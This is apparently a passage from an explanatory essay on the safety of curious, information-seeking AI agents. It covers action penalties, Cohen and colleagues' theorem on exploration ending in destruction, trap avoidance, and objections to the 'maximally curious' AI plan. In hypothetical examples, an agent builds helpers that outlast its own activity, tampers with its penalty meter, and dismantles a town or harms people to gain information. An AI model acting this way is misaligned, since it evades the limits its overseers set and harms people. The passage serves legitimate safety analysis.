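A penalty per step limits how many steps the agent takes, but not how much it does in each one. It penalizes lighting a match and opening a dam equally, so the agent has a reason to do as much as possible in each step. The designer could penalize energy use instead, because the same proof works for any quantity that is never negative and that the agent can keep at zero by stopping.

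A penalty on the agent's own actions also encourages it to delegate. If it reads 20 switches itself, the penalty is 20 × 0.05 = 1 bit, leaving a net value of 19 bits. If it can take two steps to build a machine that reads the switches and reports back while the agent waits, the penalty is only 0.1 bits, leaving 19.9. It therefore builds the machine, which may keep running long after the agent has stopped. The agent still complies with the limit because it has been active for only two steps.

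If the agent learns the penalty from a meter, it can tamper with the meter. A meter reading is as easy to fake as a reward, whereas information is hard to fake. An agent penalized for metered energy could use the delusion box that Ring and Orseau describe to show itself a reading of zero. Adding the penalty therefore gives up part of what made a knowledge-seeking agent attractive.

The limit also depends on how the designer describes the world. With a cost of 0.05 bits per active step, the three-switch world allows at most 60 active steps. If the designer defines the class so that each of 1,000 coin flips on the screen is also a fact to learn, the prior entropy is 1,003 bits and the limit rises to 20,060 steps, although the world is the same.

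Finally, the agent must always be able to stop without penalty. If it were halfway through an experiment that needed constant supervision, the designer might want to penalize it for leaving. The best available policy could then have a negative value, and the proof would no longer work.

### Exploration that ends in destruction

The agents that mix information with reward explore less and less, but this does not make their exploration safe. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that in a sufficiently dangerous world, any strongly asymptotically optimal agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The result applies to reward-seeking agents such as Inq, whose expected reward must approach the best attainable value in every computable environment.

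The theorem covers any event that a history of actions and observations can describe. Such an event is "accessible infinitely often" if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could follow some computable plan for a fixed number of steps and cause the event with probability above some fixed ε. Under the theorem, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. The agent therefore either is destroyed or loses any recurring opportunity to destroy itself.

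Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that being unable to destroy itself would mean a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, though a chess program with the same inability has lost nothing. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

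The theorem depends on a "No Heaven" assumption that, if rewards range from 0 to 1, no sequence of actions in the true world has a value that approaches 1. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not at nearly every step that matters to it.

The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose pressing a red button has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent and otherwise does nothing, and the agent has survived five presses. In another computable world, everything is the same until the sixth press, after which every reward is maximal. If the agent never presses the button again, it sees the same history in both worlds, and in the second it always falls short of the best attainable value. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press a sixth time. The same argument then applies to a seventh press, and so on.

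(The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already receives nearly maximal reward would lose almost nothing by ignoring the button.)

The agent has a 99 percent chance of surviving each press. Its chance of survival falls to 37 percent over 100 presses and 0.004 percent over 1,000, and it cannot survive infinitely many.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents and dangers that remain available in a positive fraction of all steps. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq end up destroyed or incapacitated even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

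Finite information does not prevent this, because fading exploration can still continue forever. The theorem proves that the end comes but does not establish when. For example, an agent that presses the red button with probability 1/t at step t eventually presses it fatally, but it still has a 75 percent chance of having survived after a trillion steps. That chance falls to one half only after roughly 10³⁰ steps.

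Researchers already knew that agents with a stronger guarantee, whose total losses grow more slowly than time, fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. It compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal. One member of the team recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

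AIXI may stop exploring and is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues call its behavior reasonable in light of their theorem, but that doesn't make it safe. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the paper, Cohen points out that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is optimal for some prior. He recommends that agents not explore at all and leave exploration to a person or another trusted party.

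A commenter suggested that an agent in the real world would not need to explore so exhaustively, because the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. Cohen answered that we are only "pretty sure" of this. He argued that an agent with realistic uncertainty must either give up some knowledge or risk destruction. He compared the safer choice to slowing down science in areas where a discovery could be catastrophic.

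### Why the information-seeking agent avoids traps

Orseau and colleagues claimed in 2013 that their information-seeking agent avoids actions leading into inescapable traps, which may seem to contradict the theorem. Orseau explained in his interview with MIRI that inside a trap, the agent's observations would be the same whatever it did. An agent whose only goal was to predict its observations might enter one, because it could then predict everything perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to entering the trap.

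An agent in a known trap expects no more informative observations, so its expected gain is zero, however much uncertainty it still has. An agent with three unread switches that enters such a trap loses all 3 bits it could have gained. The agent's death can have the same effect. Orseau notes that if the agent's body is part of the environment, the agent can predict that a falling anvil would end its supply of information.

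The two results concern different goals. The proof of the theorem depends on imaginary worlds that give maximal reward forever, which an asymptotically optimal agent must take seriously no matter how improbable they are. If an information-seeking agent's prior entropy is finite, no world can give it an endless series of large expected gains. The proof therefore does not carry over to a pure knowledge-seeker, which weighs every possibility by its probability. This advantage of a finite supply is limited because the agent's caution depends on what it still has to learn.

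Suppose the agent has a single chance to press the red button, which destroys it with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise tests the hypothesis, which has a probability of 2⁻²⁰. If the agent can still gain 3 bits elsewhere, pressing has an expected loss of 0.03 bits and an expected gain of only 0.00002 bits, so it refuses. It presses if it can gain less than about 0.002 bits elsewhere. As its supply of information runs out, the agent has less to lose by being destroyed, and it will accept nearly certain destruction if that is the only way it might learn anything more.

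If the dangerous option remains available, an agent that does not discount leaves it until last. For example, an agent might have three unread switches and a door that has a 99 percent chance of being a deadly trap and otherwise leads to 20 more switches. The agent reads the three switches first and then opens the door. An observer who had watched it avoid the door for a long time might wrongly conclude that the agent would never open it.

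Avoiding traps protects only the agent's access to information. Opening the dam ruins the valley, but the agent can keep observing, so the flood is not a trap in this sense.

### Would a curious AI find people interesting?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make an AI protect people. In July 2023, in an online talk about his company xAI, he said that the safest AI would be one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* He reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. Fortune (2023) also quotes him as predicting that such an AI would be "pro-humanity". *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes him making a similar comparison between planets, in which he called Earth "vastly more interesting than Mars".

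Musk did not define curiosity, but if it means expected information gain, people are interesting to the agent only to the extent that observing them reduces its uncertainty about its environment. With a finite-entropy prior, the total it can expect to learn from them is finite. Once the agent has learned nearly all of this, people may still be more interesting than Mars, but it may expect to learn more than it would from either by using the same resources for something else.

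Even while the agent can still learn from people, it may have no reason to keep them alive. Suppose it could learn 1,000 bits by observing a town for 1,000 steps, or 500 bits immediately by taking the town apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, observation is worth only about 100 bits, so the agent takes the town apart. Without discounting, it would observe the town first, then take it apart for any experiment that needed the materials.

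Because human life keeps changing, people may be an inexhaustible source of information if the agent's class treats each new song or conversation as a separate fact about the world. But in such a class the agent can also learn endlessly from weather and coin flips, so people are only one of many sources available to it. An entropy-seeking agent might prefer a random number generator, which may be far less predictable than a person.

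*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to Musk's plan. It argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. The limit on information gain supports this objection even if people are the most efficient source of truths at first, because the more the agent learns about them, the less it has left to learn.

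Shin adds that being interesting to an information-seeking agent could be bad for people. She recalls a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Such an agent would eventually have nothing more to learn from torturing them, but by then it might have run every experiment it could learn from.

Musk may have meant a different goal, such as preserving complex and interesting things because the AI values their existence. An AI with this goal could have a lasting reason to preserve people, because it would still value them after it understood them. But its designers would have to specify that value separately from curiosity.
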